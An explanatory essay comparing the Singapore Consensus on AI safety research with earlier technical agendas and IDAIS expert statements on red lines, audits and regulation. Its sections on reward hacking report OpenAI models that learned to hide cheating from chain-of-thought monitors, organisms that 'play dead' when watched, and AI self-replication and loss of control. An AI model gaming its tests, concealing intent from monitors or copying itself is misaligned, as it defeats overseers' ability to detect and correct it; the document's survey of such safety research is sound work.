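# The Singapore Consensus on AI safety research compared with earlier agendas and expert statements

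## What the Singapore Consensus is and what it is compared with

The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities lists technical research problems that, if solved, would help make AI systems trustworthy, reliable and secure. More than 100 researchers, company employees and officials discussed it in Singapore in April 2025. The organisers published it on 8 May 2025, and a revised edition followed in July 2026. Researchers have been writing technical agendas for AI safety since 2015, and since 2023 groups of prominent scientists have signed short statements that warn of the dangers of AI or ask governments and companies to act.

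The Consensus kept most of the technical problems in the earlier agendas: how to define what a system should do, how to check that it does it, and how to correct it once it is running. It added substantial material on measuring risk and monitoring AI systems after release, and an argument about which safety work rivals could share without hurting their own position. It left out nearly all the demands in the expert statements, such as the registration of advanced models with national authorities. This is mostly because it is a research agenda, and research agendas contain few demands on governments beyond research funding. The omission of a demand therefore does not mean that the contributors rejected it.

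### How the 2025 edition came about

Singapore's government held its first Singapore Conference on AI in December 2023, which produced twelve questions about the future of AI. The second took place on 26 April 2025, when a large machine-learning conference had brought some 8,500 people to the city. In *Opening Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at Singapore Conference on AI*, Josephine Teo (2025), the minister for digital development, told participants they were there "to co-create a roadmap for global AI safety research". She also hoped the day would lead into policy discussions, including a ministers' roundtable a month later.

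The Singapore meeting came after the United States and the United Kingdom refused, in February 2025, to sign the joint declaration of the AI summit in Paris. Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who helped to plan the meeting, told Davies (2025), in *There is a global consensus for AI safety despite Paris Summit backlash*, that Paris had "left a misimpression that people don't agree about AI safety". On SCAI's page *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, the organisers likewise describe the aim as demonstrating "substantial consensus". A text written to demonstrate agreement will tend to leave out points its contributors disagree on.

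An eight-member planning committee wrote the first draft. Its members were Dawn Song and Stuart Russell of Berkeley, Xue Lan and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University, Yoshua Bengio and Tegan Maharaj of the Canadian institute Mila, Luke Ong of Nanyang Technological University, and Tegmark. According to Song, Xue and colleagues (2025), the committee sent this draft to every participant, and people from 11 countries discussed it on 26 April. The draft then went through several rounds of revision based on written and in-person comments. Two of the five writing coordinators worked for the Infocomm Media Development Authority, the Singaporean state agency that ran the event. The final text was published only twelve days after the meeting, which suggests that the committee's draft already had most of the final structure.

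The participants came from universities, AI companies, governments and civil society. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI all had employees on the contributor list. So did the EU's AI Office and the AI safety institutes of the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. Non-profit groups such as the Future of Life Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute also took part.

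The 2025 edition is good evidence of what a broad group of specialists thought worth studying, but it does not commit any company or state to anything. All contributors gave their views "in their individual capacities", and Song and colleagues mention rounds of comment but no vote or signing. Davies reported that "leaders from 11 countries" attended, but the officials on the contributor list come mostly from technical institutes and agencies. No contributor gives a US federal agency as an affiliation, and the Chinese contributors come from universities and research institutes, with no one from DeepSeek or Alibaba.

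### Scope and the three areas

The Consensus deals with general-purpose AI, meaning AI that can do, or be adapted to do, a wide range of tasks. Examples include chatbots and agents (systems that plan and act with little human oversight). Song and colleagues cover only technical research, not policy research. They consider technical solutions "necessary but not sufficient" for safety, which will also depend on how well people study the risks and build the solutions into organisations' risk management.

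Technical research can be closely tied to policy. One topic in the 2025 edition is hardware that could show whether a country is keeping to an international agreement on AI. The edition covers how to build such hardware, which counts as a technical question, but not whether countries should make the agreement, which is a policy question.

The Singapore Consensus is structured around defence in depth, which means using several layers of protection so that the failure of one does not cause harm. The 2025 edition divides research into three areas.

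Risk assessment means finding out how severe and how likely a possible harm is. In an uplift study, for example, researchers measure how much better people with access to an AI system do at a dangerous task, such as planning a cyberattack, than people without access. The results can show whether a system has crossed a threshold that calls for action.

Development covers everything up to the finished system, and its vocabulary comes from safety engineering. A specification defines how the system should behave. Validation checks whether the specification and the finished system meet people's needs. Verification provides evidence or proof that the system meets its specification. A system can pass verification and still fail validation if the specification was wrong. The standard example is reward hacking, where a system scores well on its stated objective without doing what its designers intended.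 Song and colleagues cite a case from OpenAI in which a model wrote "let's hack" and then found programs that passed the tests without solving the problem. When OpenAI trained the model not to make such plans, it learned to disguise them.

The Consensus uses "control" to mean monitoring a finished system and intervening where needed. This includes switching the system off, which can be difficult because it may run on many machines at once, and if it is driving a car, something else has to take over the driving. A capable system might also act to prevent its own shutdown, which connects this topic to loss of control, where AI operates outside human control with no clear way to regain it. The control area also included societal resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm caused by AI, until that became a separate fourth area in 2026.

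The areas overlap. For example, a company might put a filter in front of a language model to block questions about biological weapons. The filter is a form of control if "the system" means the model alone, but it belongs to development if the system includes the filter. (The 2025 edition uses this example in a figure caption, though the area numbers there do not match its definitions.) Which area a topic falls in therefore means little when comparing the Consensus with older documents that divide the field differently.

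The term "area of mutual interest" is used across all three areas and means safety work that rivals gain from sharing. Song and colleagues take it from a 2025 paper by Bucknall and colleagues on where geopolitical rivals could cooperate. Their example is the aircraft makers Boeing and Airbus, which compete for customers but share information about accidents because a crash hurts the whole industry. They suggest that AI companies and countries could similarly share risk thresholds and reports of serious incidents. Telling others that a new system poses a global risk of criminal misuse may benefit everyone, but some safety work falls outside the category, such as methods for drawing even more dangerous capabilities out of a system, which could be too sensitive to publish.

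### Agendas and statements

A research agenda sets out technical problems for researchers to work on. An expert statement is a short signed text that warns of a danger or asks governments and companies to act. The Consensus is an agenda, although its name sounds more like a declaration. In *Strengthening global AI Safety*, officials of the Singaporean agency that ran the meeting call it a "shared research agenda". Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) state in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* that it is "not a policy document".

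Red lines, which are behaviours or capabilities that an AI system must not be allowed to reach, illustrate the difference. The 2025 edition lists developing technical red lines among the "frontiers for future work", next to better test methods. In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, developers "must demonstrate" to national authorities that their systems will not cross such lines. A person could consistently support both, since the agenda describes an open problem for researchers and the statement puts a duty on companies.

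The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are a series of meetings between scientists from China and the West that began in England in October 2023. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, 24 experts signed the statement from the second meeting, held in Beijing in March 2024. The organisers report in *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* that the participants then put their proposal to senior Chinese officials. The next statement came from Venice in September 2024. *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024) records that the participants there worked on ways to prevent breaches of the red lines. The best-known expert statement is the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published in 2023 with the signatures of leading researchers and heads of AI companies.

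The earlier agendas include *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015), *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) and *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021). *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* concentrated on accidents in machine learning.

Some documents combine the two kinds. The 2015 agenda, which was the basis for an open letter with more than 8,000 signatures, included law and economics among the subjects to study. *Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress*, which Bengio, Hinton and colleagues published in *Science* in 2024, combines research priorities with proposals for governments. Only the research parts of these documents can be fairly compared with the Consensus.

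| Date | Document | Author or convener | Kind | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* | Russell and colleagues | Research agenda | Give examples of research worth doing, in support of an open letter |
| 2016 | *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* | Amodei and colleagues | Research agenda | Interest machine-learning researchers in accident risk |
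| 2021 | *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* | Hendrycks and colleagues | Research agenda | Set out open problems for the same field |
| 2023 | *Statement on AI Risk* | Center for AI Safety | Expert statement | Warn the public and governments |
| March 2024 | *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* | IDAIS, Beijing | Expert statement | Ask governments, above all, to act |
| 2024 | *Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress* | Bengio, Hinton and colleagues | Mixed | Advise researchers and governments |
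| September 2024 | *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* | IDAIS, Venice | Expert statement | Ask states and developers to act |
| May 2025 | The Consensus, 2025 edition | Song and colleagues | Research agenda | Identify shared research priorities |
| July 2026 | The Consensus, 2026 edition | Bengio and colleagues | Research agenda | Update those priorities |

### Declared sources and missing ones

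The main source of the 2025 edition is the International AI Safety Report, a survey of the science that Bengio chaired and 33 governments backed. Song and colleagues describe their text as a synthesis of research proposals from that report and from other "research prioritisation frameworks", of which they name thirteen:

- from AI companies, Anthropic's *Recommended Directions* (2025), Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) and OpenAI's *How We Think about Safety and Alignment* (2024);
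- from government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute's priority research areas for its Challenge Fund (2025) and guidelines on misuse risk from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (2025);
- from researchers, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), *Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress* (2024), Weidinger and colleagues' *Ethical and Social Risks of Harm from Language Models* (2021), Ji and colleagues' *AI Alignment* (2023), Li and colleagues' *Trustworthy AI* (2023), Anwar and colleagues' *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), Reuel and colleagues' *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) and MIT's *AI Risk Repository* (2024).

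None of these is older than 2021. The full bibliography of 148 entries includes older work, but not *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* or any of the IDAIS statements. The omission of *Concrete Problems* is surprising, since the 2016 paper has headings for two topics that the Consensus also covers, reward hacking and scalable oversight (supervising AI when direct human checking is too costly or too difficult).

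A shared idea therefore does not prove direct borrowing. By 2025 these problems were widely known in the field, and the committee could have learned of them by several routes. John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt were two of the six people who wrote *Concrete Problems* and two of the four who wrote *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, and Steinhardt was also a contributor in Singapore. On scalable oversight, Song and colleagues cite, among other works, a 2018 paper on debate between AI systems. Two of its three authors had also worked on *Concrete Problems*. IDAIS and the Singapore Consensus also have people in common, since Bengio and Xue both signed the IDAIS Beijing statement and sat on the Singapore planning committee.

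The Singapore Consensus cites the 2015 agenda only once, as one of four references for the claim that AI systems may engage in sabotage. But Russell and Tegmark are two of the three names on the agenda and two of the eight on the Consensus committee, and both texts explain verification with the same question, "did I build the system right?" The shared authors and matching words are better evidence than the citation that the Consensus draws on the agenda.

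## Technical agendas from 2015 to 2024 and what the Consensus kept

### The 2015 framework

Russell and colleagues sorted research by the ways an AI system can go wrong. Verification means proving that a system has certain formal properties ("did I build the system right?"). Validity means ensuring that a system that meets its formal requirements does not also do things nobody wanted ("did I build the right system?"). Security means stopping outsiders from manipulating the system. Control means keeping meaningful human control once the system is running ("OK, I built the system wrong; can I fix it?").

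Verification does not guarantee validity. A verification proof shows that if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the system's behaviour satisfies requirements ψ. The system can still be bad, because φ may be false in the real world or ψ may be the wrong requirement. Russell and colleagues give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible. If it can also empty its container, it will dump the same dirt and clean it up repeatedly. That satisfies ψ, but ψ should have specified how clean the floor must be. A proof cannot catch this kind of mistake, because nobody has a formal definition of "desirable" to check ψ against.

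The Singapore Consensus uses the same two questions for verification and validation as the 2015 agenda, but it defines verification more broadly. In 2015, verification meant methods that give high confidence that a system satisfies formal constraints. In 2025, it covers any "qualitative or quantitative justifications or guarantees", including red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model). Formal proof is now one form of verification among several, and the Consensus accepts that it cannot yet give strong assurances about the most advanced systems. The meaning of "validity" has also changed, and the 2025 glossary uses the word for how well a test measures what it is meant to measure.

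The Singapore Consensus keeps most of the 2015 structure. Validity became "specification and validation", verification kept its heading, and control grew into one of the three main areas. Bengio and colleagues kept the specification, validation and verification headings in 2026. Security no longer has its own heading, and its contents are now spread across robustness, containment and secure facilities for outside auditors. Russell and colleagues covered their four headings twice, once for the near term and once for future systems with human-like breadth. Song and colleagues make a similar division only within control, where they separate conventional methods from the problem of controlling AI that matches or far exceeds human ability. Corrigibility, a long-term topic in 2015, is in the second group.

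The 2015 agenda also covered economics, law and autonomous weapons. The Singapore Consensus excludes policy research, so it keeps little of this beyond measuring AI's effects on jobs and getting AI systems to follow the law. Autonomous weapons are not among its topics.

The matching questions are weaker evidence of borrowing than they look, because Song and colleagues describe verification and validation as central concepts in systems engineering, and the committee could have learned them there. Better evidence is a quotation from Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni, who argued in 1994 that society would reject autonomous agents "unless we have some credible means of making them safe". The Consensus and the 2015 agenda both quote this sentence to introduce their technical work on reliable systems. Since Russell and Tegmark helped plan the Consensus, its development area probably comes fairly directly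 from the 2015 agenda.

### Side effects

The 2016 agenda was narrower. Amodei and colleagues dealt with accidents, where a designer has a particular task in mind but the system produces harmful and unexpected results. They derived five problems from three possible causes: the designer wrote down the wrong objective, the right objective is impractical to check often, or the system learns badly even with the right objective. They illustrated the problems with a fictional robot that cleans an office.

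Side effects come from objectives that leave things out. A robot whose only reward is for moving a box may knock over a vase that is in the way of its fastest route. The designer could add a penalty for broken vases, but an office contains too many breakable things to list.

Amodei and colleagues therefore suggested a general penalty for changing the environment, but "change" is hard to define. If the robot compares the room with how it looked at the start, it will try to prevent all changes, including those that people make. It could instead compare the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing, but suddenly doing nothing is not safe for a robot that is carrying a heavy box. They also considered limiting the robot's influence, so that it would not bring a bucket of water into a room full of electronics. Empowerment, the best-known measure of influence, reflects how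 precisely an agent can control its surroundings. It is a poor guide to harm because a button that cuts the power to a million homes counts as only one bit of empowerment.

The Singapore Consensus has no topic on penalising impact. It mentions side effects as something a good specification should avoid, and its nearest heading is "avoiding reward hacking and unintended consequences". One remedy that Amodei and colleagues suggested in 2016 does survive there: cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine and a person work together towards the person's goals. The Consensus recommends "assistance games", where the system has to work out a user's goals while uncertain about them, and cites the original paper on the cooperative method.

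### Reward hacking, from the robot to "let's hack"

Reward hacking kept its name and meaning. The 2015 vacuum cleaner was already an example, although Russell and colleagues discussed it under validity. In the 2016 version, a robot rewarded for an office free of messes can earn the reward by cleaning, but also by switching off its vision or covering the mess with something it can't see through. If it is rewarded for each mess it cleans up, it can make more messes. If the designers notice that good cleaning uses a lot of bleach and reward bleach consumption, the robot can pour the bleach down the drain. This last case illustrates Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being useful once it becomes a target.

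There were also real cases by then. Amodei and colleagues describe an evolutionary algorithm that was supposed to produce a circuit that kept time, but instead produced a radio that picked up signals from a nearby computer.

Amodei and colleagues proposed about ten remedies for reward hacking, none of which they thought would solve the problem alone. One was to make the reward function an agent that looks for situations the robot rates highly and a human would not. This agent would have to be more powerful than the robot. Designers could also cap the reward, but a cap would not stop a cleaning robot from closing its eyes to avoid seeing a mess. They could also set a trip wire, which is a loophole they leave deliberately and monitor, so that they can stop the system as soon as it exploits it. Amodei and colleagues warned that a sufficiently capable system might recognize the trip wire and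 do something less obvious instead.

Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021), in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, called the problem "proxy gaming". In their example, an agent trained on a boat-racing game got a high score by going the wrong way, catching fire and hitting other boats. They wanted reward functions that are harder to fool and monitoring for deception, though they expected that some systems might evade monitoring. In one earlier experiment, simple digital organisms evolved to detect when they were being observed and "play dead", then behaved differently afterwards.

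The case in the 2025 edition comes from OpenAI, where Baker, Huizinga and colleagues studied reasoning models that write computer code. Automatic tests scored the code, serving the same role as the robot's mess detector. Reasoning models write out their working in ordinary language (a "chain of thought") before they act, and "let's hack" appeared in that text.

Because the plan was in plain words, a second model could read it and flag the cheating. Baker and colleagues found that this can be far more effective than watching only what a model does. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that penalising models during training whenever their reasoning showed an intention to cheat did not stop most of the misbehaviour, and that the models hid their intent instead.

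Goodhart's law applied to the remedy too. The model was now scored partly on whether its reasoning looked honest, and it could improve that score while still cheating. This left the developer worse off in one respect, because they could no longer detect the cheating from the chain of thought as they had before. The result also resembles the 2016 worry that a system might avoid trip wires, except that here training taught the model to do so. The evidence is from coding tasks, where researchers can inspect a program and see that it cheats. In work that is harder to check, they might not notice that anything was hidden.

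Song and colleagues describe the case under specification and return to the danger under verification, warning that training pressure on a model's reasoning can make that reasoning actively misleading. They also discuss reward tampering, in which a system interferes with the mechanism that evaluates it. Amodei and colleagues had treated this as an especially difficult form of reward hacking, and by 2025 language models had shown early signs of it.

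### Scalable oversight

The cleaning robot should throw away sweet wrappers but put aside a stray phone. It can ask people whether they have lost anything, but not about every object. Amodei and colleagues' ideal objective was how happy the user would be after spending a few hours looking at the result in detail. Nobody has time to do that for every training example, so the robot has to rely mostly on signals that are quick to check, such as whether there is visible dirt on the floor.

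For scalable oversight, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" mainly proposed semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which the system sees its true reward only some of the time. The system has to learn which easily obtained signals predict the reward and when it can trust them. As a first experiment, the paper suggested simple control tasks with the reward shown in a random 10% of attempts.

In 2016, the term referred to cases where human judgement was good but time-consuming. Song and colleagues use it for techniques that may let "less capable systems" oversee more capable ones. The supervisor in this case might study the work for hours and still miss its flaws. Developers therefore need different remedies, such as giving the weaker supervisor more computing power, having several strong systems debate each other, or using a trusted weaker model to monitor an untrusted stronger one. Song and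 colleagues caution that the first two might not work for superhuman systems.

The meaning of "scalable oversight" changed gradually. Amodei and colleagues had already suggested a hierarchy in which one AI agent delegates tasks to others, and some of them co-wrote the 2018 paper on debate. By 2024, *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, by Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, discussed scalable oversight under the evaluation of language models, along with the fallibility of human evaluators. OpenAI's monitoring work is a small example of the newer meaning, since Baker and colleagues used GPT-4o to monitor the stronger o3-mini, whereas the checker proposed in 2016 had to be more powerful than the system it checked.

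### Safe exploration and distributional shift

A robot that learns to mop by trial and error has to experiment, but it should not put a wet mop in an electrical outlet. Amodei and colleagues suggested learning from human demonstrations, practising in simulation, or exploring only where mistakes are recoverable. For example, a quadcopter can experiment freely high above the ground because someone has time to rescue it.

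Safe exploration has no heading in the 2025 edition. The nearest proposals are to contain risky systems and to have a second AI block an agent's dangerous actions before it takes them. The 2021 agenda already no longer listed the topic separately, and it is not one of the 18 challenges in the 2024 agenda. This is probably because language models get much of their ability from existing text, not from trying things out in the world. That reason applies less to agents that can use computers and the internet.

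Distributional shift is a difference between the conditions a system was trained in and those it is used in. Harsh cleaning materials that worked on a factory floor could do damage in an office, and a robot that had not encountered pets in training might try to wash one with soap. Amodei and colleagues wanted a system to perform well in new conditions and, where it could not, to detect that it was performing badly.

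They discussed reweighting the training data so that situations more common in use than in training count for more. If p₀(x) is how often a situation x occurs in training and p*(x) how often it occurs in use, each training example gets the weight p*(x)/p₀(x). This works only if the right answer in a given situation is the same in training and in use, which the designers cannot test, and it becomes very unreliable when the two sets of conditions differ greatly. They also suggested training under many different conditions and having the system ask a human when it is unsure.

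Song and colleagues cover unfamiliar conditions under robustness, together with deliberate attacks. Most of the detail is about attacks such as "jailbreaks", which are inputs that get a model past its safeguards. Their one clear example of changed conditions is a self-driving car that is safe among human drivers but may be unsafe among other self-driving cars. They keep much less of the earlier idea that a system should detect situations it can't handle, apart from a mention of anomaly detectors.

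| Problem in 2016 | Nearest topic in the 2025 edition | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Side effects | Reward hacking and unintended consequences | Lost its separate place |
| Reward hacking | Reward hacking and unintended consequences | Kept its heading and meaning |
| Scalable oversight | Scalable oversight | Kept its heading, changed meaning |
| Safe exploration | Containment; blocking an agent's unsafe actions | Lost its separate place |
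| Distributional shift | Robustness training and testing | Lost its separate place, merged with attacks |

### Language models and misuse before Singapore

Misuse was outside the scope of the 2016 agenda, but Amodei and colleagues included it in a closing list of related problems, where they distinguished attacks on an AI system from attacks that use one. Their scheme for accidents also had critics. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) matched three of the accident problems with real-world cases to look for aspects that existing frameworks did not adequately address.

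Hendrycks and colleagues presented their 2021 agenda as a list revised and expanded "with the benefit of five years of hindsight". They divided the field into robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety. They placed misuse under monitoring because tools that detect unusual behaviour could also reveal people using AI for cyberattacks or weapons research.

Developers of language models also faced a new problem, because they might not know what their own models could do. Larger versions of GPT-3, for example, could do arithmetic although nobody had explicitly trained them to. Hendrycks and colleagues recommended scanning models for hazardous abilities, such as giving instructions for building bombs. The 2025 edition includes a similar topic under risk assessment.

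Systemic safety concerned the world around the AI system. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted to use machine learning to defend computer networks and to help political leaders make better forecasts. They also illustrated their agenda with slices of Swiss cheese, where each slice represents a layer of protection with holes in different places. Song and colleagues use the same idea, defence in depth, but credit the International AI Safety Report for their version.

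The 2024 agenda was about language models. Anwar and colleagues argued that these models raise problems that earlier agendas had not discussed, and they listed more than 200 research questions, most of them about the size of a graduate thesis. The topics include jailbreaks, poisoned training data, AI agents, and groups of agents that fail together or collude. They also warned that a model's written reasoning may be misleading, a year before OpenAI published the "let's hack" case. Several people who wrote this agenda later worked on the Consensus, including Bengio and Maharaj from the planning committee, the writing coordinator Stephen Casper and the contributor Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh.

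A comparison with the 2016 agenda alone would therefore make the Consensus look more original than it is. Agendas that it lists as sources already covered misuse, hazardous capabilities and agents. The Consensus also leaves out parts of the 2024 agenda. Anwar and colleagues made in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a new task from examples in its prompt, one of their challenges because it could let users bring out dangerous abilities after safety training. The 2025 edition of the Consensus has no topic on it. It also omits their chapter on governance, because it excludes policy research.

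## Expert statements since 2023 and what the Consensus left out

The *Statement on AI Risk* (2023) is a single sentence in which its signatories called reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It proposes no specific measures, so people could use it to support very different ones. *Taking control* (2023), a policy paper, quotes it while arguing for moving work on the most advanced AI into a secure international facility.

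The IDAIS scientists were more specific. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University, convened their first meeting with Bengio, Russell and Zhang as co-conveners at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, in October 2023. Their statement, IDAIS (2023), recommended that governments require registration of models above a certain capability, including open-source copies, and independent audits of the developers of the most advanced models. It also called for the immediate shutdown of every copy of any system that crossed a red line, but did not yet list the red lines. The scientists asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety.

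### The red lines of Beijing

The list came from the second meeting, in March 2024. The IDAIS signatories in Beijing proposed five red lines and described the list as incomplete:

- Autonomous replication or improvement: a system must not have the ability to make copies of itself, or to make itself better, unless people explicitly approve and help. Creating a new system of similar or greater ability also counts.
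- Power seeking: no system should act to increase its power and influence unduly.
- Assisting weapon development: no system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions.
- Cyberattacks: no system should be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
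- Deception: no system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about its likelihood or capability of crossing the other four lines.

Enforcing the other lines depends on the deception line, since regulators can't enforce a limit if the system can fool their tests. The power-seeking line covers what a system does, but the lines on replication, cyberattacks and deception cover what it is able to do. A system that could copy itself but never did would still cross the replication line.

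To enforce the red lines, the signatories wanted countries to register advanced models and large training runs and to adopt matching rules. Access to global markets would depend on an international audit of a country's regulations. They also asked researchers to "operationalize" the red lines (turn them into something testable) before there was a serious risk of a system crossing them.

### The Venice proposals

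Six months later, the IDAIS statement from Venice added detail on enforcement. For emergency preparedness, it called for each state to have an authority that could detect and respond to AI incidents. It also called for an international body through which these authorities would agree on model registration, incident reporting and contingency plans.

For safety assurance, they proposed early-warning thresholds, levels of capability that suggest a model may be getting close to a red line. Models below these thresholds would need only limited testing. For models above them, developers would have to submit a safety case, a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community that the design is safe. States could require independent experts to approve the safety case before further training or release. Monitoring would continue after release, and automatic checks could shut a model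 down if someone used it outside the conditions it was designed for.

The third proposal was that global funds pay for independent safety and verification research. "Verification" here mainly meant checking developers' and states' claims about their AI, while in the Consensus it means giving evidence that a system meets its specification. The first methods would let states check a developer's test results. Later ones might use audits, software records or mechanisms built into AI chips to let states check each other's declarations of large training runs.

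### The case for regulation in *Science*

Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023), in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, argued more fully for demands of this kind, starting from the speed of progress. Each year, investment in training the leading models was tripling, while AI chips were becoming 1.4 times more cost-effective and training algorithms 2.5 times more efficient. Together, these rates imply a roughly tenfold annual increase in the effective computing power behind the leading models. Meanwhile, only an estimated 1–3% of AI publications were about safety.

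They described two ways that people could lose control of AI. In the first, an AI system ends up with a goal nobody intended, through reward hacking or distributional shift. It might then gain people's trust, acquire money and copy itself across servers to avoid human intervention. The second could happen without any plotting by the system. Companies and armies that pay people to check AI decisions may lose out to rivals that don't, so they gradually hand over more decisions to AI.

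"Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" lists nine research areas. Making AI reliably safe would take breakthroughs in five of them: oversight and honesty, robustness, interpretability, inclusive development, and emerging problems such as systems that interfere with their own rewards. The other four would support regulation or limit the damage if regulation failed: tests for dangerous capabilities, tests of alignment, risk assessment, and resilience.

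All nine have a counterpart in the 2025 edition of the Consensus, which names the paper as a source. Sören Mindermann, one of the paper's 25 authors, was also a writing coordinator for both editions. In the 2023 text, decisions that depend on AI not crossing a red line need large safety margins, and better tests would allow smaller ones. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) likewise argues that better measurement would reduce "the need for large safety margins", but connects this to risk thresholds rather than red lines.

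The governance half of the paper has no counterpart in the Consensus. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues did not know how fast AI would advance, so they proposed rules that take effect automatically when AI reaches certain capabilities and relax if progress slows. They said governments should protect whistleblowers, give outside auditors access from the start of a model's development, and hold developers liable for harm they could have foreseen and prevented. They also wanted governments to be ready to license or halt the development of exceptionally capable systems. Until such rules were complete, they wanted companies to publish "if-then" commitments, which set out what a company will do if it finds a particular dangerous capability in its systems.

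### What became of the demands

Both editions of the Consensus make red lines a research problem. Song and colleagues treat them as a kind of risk threshold. For example, a system that could substantially help malicious users carry out cyberattacks might count as an unacceptable risk.

The term "red lines" is more prominent in the 2026 edition. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues want "operationalizable red lines" for loss of control and for an "intelligence explosion", where automated AI research speeds up progress beyond what society can manage. This is close to the task that the Beijing signatories gave researchers. The edition's policy summary refers readers to the section on loss-of-control risk for this work, but that section does not mention red lines. Neither edition lists its own red lines or proposes that anyone enforce them.

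Later calls for spending on safety research dropped the specific figure. The Ditchley and Beijing signatories had asked for a third of AI research and development budgets, as had Bengio, Hinton and colleagues. The Venice statement had already changed this to "a significant fraction" of global spending. Song and colleagues call for "accelerated investment" in research, and the 2026 edition for "accelerated public and private investment". Outsiders with access to a company's accounts could check whether it spends a third of its research budget on safety, but would struggle to check whether its investment has "accelerated" enough. The change is more likely to have happened because the contributors, who included company employees, would have found it hard to agree on a figure. The limited scope of the Consensus explains it less well, because a research agenda could easily include a funding target.

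The Consensus kept more of the verification proposal than of the others. Song and colleagues recommend research on hardware that could help verify compliance with international agreements. They also want testing arrangements in which the auditor can't directly access the model's parameters and the developer can't see exactly which tests the auditor runs. The 2026 edition describes the hardware in more detail, including chips that could record who is running what, where and how much, in a form that other parties to an agreement could trust without seeing trade secrets. This covers much of the technical work that the Venice signatories wanted, but not the global funds to keep it independent.

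The remaining demands fared as follows.

| Demand | 2025 edition | 2026 edition, main report |
|---|---|---|
| Register advanced models | No registration; research on tracing models and tracking AI hardware | No registration; research on how authorities could learn about AI that companies use internally |
| Require outside audits | Research on secure access for auditors | Same research |
| Require safety cases | Research on the evidence for them | Same research |
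| Require incident reports | Shared reporting as something rivals could gain from | Same, plus an appeal to policymakers for more reporting by developers |
| Shut down systems that cross a red line | Research on off-switches | Off-switches lose their entry; the companion report on AI agents covers "interruptibility" |
| License or halt development, impose liability, protect whistleblowers | Absent | Absent |

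The Consensus also leaves out new regulatory institutions. The 2026 edition discusses designing institutions for AI agents, but these are things like markets and reputation systems that would encourage agents to behave well.

### Catastrophic risk

The expert statements treat the risk of catastrophe as a reason to act now. In Beijing, the IDAIS signatories warned of "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes". The 2025 edition of the Consensus uses a similar warning to argue for more research. In a passage on how much experts disagree, it cites the International AI Safety Report, which found that some experts consider loss of control in the next several years implausible and others consider it likely. It then quotes in full, as an example, the 2023 extinction statement signed by leading scientists and company heads, and concludes that the "diversity of opinion"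 shows a need for better ways of assessing the risk.

The 2026 edition drops the quotation and the passage on disagreement. Its warnings are more concrete and more immediate. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues write that a major biological attack using AI "may be possible within months or years". They also describe credible fears that some AI systems could soon become like an invasive species in cyberspace. They still judge that current systems are not capable enough to cause a loss of control.

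The Beijing signatories set a red line on autonomous replication, but Song and colleagues do not include self-copying in their list of abilities that could help a system undermine human control. The list includes evading oversight, carrying out cyberattacks and seizing money or computing resources, and a system that seized computers could use them to run copies of itself. The list also includes AI research and development, which covers part of what the Beijing signatories meant by a system improving itself.

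By 2026, researchers had experimental results on autonomous replication. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues recommend tracking it as a possible precursor to loss of control, and they cite papers including *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. They caution that such results concern individual abilities, measured with a particular model, task, budget and set of tools. The results do not show that current systems could escape human control altogether.

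Whether any system has crossed the Beijing line depends on how the line is read. It forbids the ability to copy without human approval and assistance, so a successful copy in a laboratory might count as a breach. But the researchers approved the experiment and gave the model its tools, which might count as assistance. The World Economic Forum (2025) gives "engaging in unauthorized self-replication" as an example of a red line, which a system would breach only by copying itself without permission. To test for the ability, testers would help the system as much as the rule allows and see whether it succeeds, while to test for unauthorized copying they would watch whether it copies itself when nobody has asked it to. A system that recognises the second kind of test might not do so. The Consensus is right to treat this as unfinished research. A regulator could not enforce the Beijing sentence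 as written without first settling these questions.

### Whether leaving out the demands weakened the Consensus

One objection to the Consensus's narrow scope is that a company can agree that safety cases deserve more study and never submit one without violating the Consensus. The 2026 edition contains good evidence for this objection. In it, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues write that researchers had known for years how to mitigate some of the past year's prominent incidents, but that market incentives alone were not enough to prevent them. More research would probably have done little about those cases.

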